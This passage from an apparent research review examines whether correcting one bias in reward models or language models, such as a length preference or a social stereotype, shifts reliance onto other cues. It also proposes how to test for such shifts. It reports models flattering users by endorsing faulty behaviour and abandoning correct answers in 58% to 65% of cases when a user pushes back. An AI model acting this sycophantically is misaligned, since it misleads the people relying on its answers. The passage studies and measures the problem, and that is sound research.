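A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy by favouring replies that endorse the user's behaviour. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the author's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after adjustment for differences between models and posts. But sycophancy showed no clear trend as the penalty increased in the GRPO experiment. When a user questioned a correct answer, the model abandoned it in 58%, 65% and 60% of cases at successively higher penalties.

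### A length correction that passed its own check

A second experiment shows that a reward model can appear free of length bias but still rely on length when it matters. The researchers tested a form of length regression from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fitted across many prompts. The regression reduced the average size of the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models.

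But a reward model that selects the best reply only compares replies to the same prompt, and there the average size of the correlation between reward and length rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, for example, a mild preference for longer replies (0.07) became a stronger preference for shorter ones (−0.14). When each model chose the best of 64 replies, the correction improved the choices of two reward models, worsened those of two others, and had no clear effect on the fifth.

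Fein and colleagues' method, which removes a length direction from the reward model's representations, did better on the same test. It lowered the average size of the correlation within prompts to 0.04 and improved the selected replies for four of the five models. After the correction, the replies selected by the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, won only 46% of comparisons with those it had selected before.

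The experiment measured only remaining or reversed reliance on length, so the lower quality could come from overcorrecting for length or from a shift to another cue.

### Thirty published corrections

*Reward Bias Substitution* reviewed 30 published works on correcting preference-based training and found none that reported enough to establish a successful mitigation by its definition. For five of them, there is evidence that quality fell in at least one setting, though for two of the five it comes from tests of length corrections in *Reward Bias Substitution* itself. Another twelve reported better replies after training or selection but did not track a stated list of other cues. The remaining thirteen did not isolate the correction's effect on quality.

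The twelve include two methods from earlier sections, Crome and C2PO. Crome's evaluation tracked reply length and found that refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, but it did not measure confidence or flattery in the selected replies. C2PO's evaluation covered several biases, but it measured accuracy on test questions rather than how often each cue appeared in the model's own writing.

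The review applies a strict standard, under which a method succeeds only if no other spurious feature changes beyond random variation, so it does not show that these methods failed. But it does show that the published results provide little evidence about substitution. None of the 30 works measured confidence after training or selection, although confidence seems to be one of the features that a length correction is most likely to affect.

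### Correcting one social bias and measuring others

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one social bias affects others. They applied four debiasing methods to ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Each method targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, and the researchers then used StereoSet to measure all four types of stereotype.

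Each StereoSet example has a context and three possible continuations. For the context "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotyped continuation says that he doesn't speak English, another says that he went to college and teaches, and an unrelated one is about dogs. The stereotype score, SS, is the percentage of examples in which the model finds the stereotyped continuation more probable than the one that contradicts the stereotype, so 50 is ideal. The coherence score, LMS, is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the two relevant continuations to the unrelated one. The main measure combines them:

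ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS)/50

This combined score improved significantly on the targeted bias in 20.6% of the 160 interventions. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of the 480 measurements of untargeted biases. On average, methods that targeted race lowered the score for race by 1.7 points and the score for profession by 3.2.

The combined score also falls when a model becomes less coherent, so these figures do not show that stereotyping moved from one group to another. If a model's stereotype score stays at 60, a drop in coherence from 90 to 80 lowers its combined score from 72 to 64. Coherence did fall in seven of the ten models, and the smaller models generally lost more.

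Many of the interventions also failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit, which changes some of the model's weights, lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs. The other three methods did so in only 35% to 45% of runs. Two of them subtract a bias direction from the model's activations, and one adds an instruction to the prompt. When a method does not reduce the targeted bias, harm elsewhere is a side effect rather than substitution.

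A plot of the stereotype scores alone provides better evidence. It shows a dense cluster of interventions that reduced stereotyping for the target category but increased it for others, alongside interventions that reduced it for both. Chand and colleagues suggest that models represent these social categories in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others. They found the largest side effects, both good and bad, for religion, but StereoSet has only 78 religion examples in this test, so a changed preference in one example moves the stereotype score by 1.3 points.

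### Whether studies of transfer looked for substitution

Some debiasing methods reduce reliance on cues they did not target, which seems to contradict the idea that reliance moves elsewhere. The evidence against that idea is stronger when researchers measure those other cues separately. Chua and colleagues did, and none of the eight untrained cues had a stronger effect after their consistency training. This is the best evidence that substitution is not inevitable, but it comes from one model, and the same kind of training increased planted answers in GPT-OSS-20B. That increase also shows why an average across cues is not enough, since a large fall for one cue can hide a rise for another.

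Studies that report only better accuracy on new data are weaker evidence that a model has not shifted to another shortcut. Feder and colleagues' clinical model improved on notes from other institutions, but their experiments did not measure which features it used there. Accuracy can rise even when a model replaces the targeted cue with another shortcut, if the targeted cue did more harm.

Fein and colleagues provide partial evidence against such a shift in reward models. Removing three biases together hardly affected the models' general accuracy, and the corrections worked on replies unlike those used to design them. In DeBERTa, for instance, removing the length direction found in maths solutions reduced the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. However, their main results report each correction's effect on the bias it targets and on general performance,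 so they don't show whether removing one bias strengthened another.

### What an adequate test has to measure

To detect substitution, researchers have to measure untargeted cues in the behaviour that the correction produces. For reward models, *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends several steps:

1. Train a chatbot on the scores from before and after the correction, or have each version of the reward model select the best of many replies, and compare the results.
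2. Measure a stated list of untargeted cues in these replies, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy.
3. Measure quality in a way that does not depend on the reward model.
4. Repeat the comparison with at least two unrelated starting models.
5. Report the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

The choice of quality measure matters a great deal. In the length-penalty experiment, with MMLU as the only measure, the shorter replies would have seemed just as good. Researchers should also report whether each cue rose or fell, because the paper's categories count both as substitution.

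A longer list of cues makes substitution easier to detect but also produces more false positives. If a correction has no effect on ten independent cues, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. Averages can also miss changes that cancel out, such as a chatbot becoming more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones. A test can only rule out a shift to the cues on its list.

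If quality falls, varying the strength of the correction can help explain why. An improvement at partial strength suggests that the full correction was too strong. If no strength helps, the correction may have removed useful information. Fein and colleagues varied the strength when they removed reward models' preferences for replies labelled with low, medium or high confidence. They measured the correlation between the confidence label a model preferred and whether it had judged the answer correctly.

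| Reward model | No correction | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times full strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Full strength worked best for Skywork-Qwen-8B but removed useful information from the other two models. Testing only one strength, or only one reward model, could therefore have made the method look either successful or harmful.

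Researchers can repeat the editing test on a classifier for every known cue, before and after retraining, and check accuracy on examples where each cue points to the wrong answer. They also need several training runs, because HANS scores vary so much between runs that comparing a single run before and after a repair could suggest the classifier had switched cues when it hadn't.
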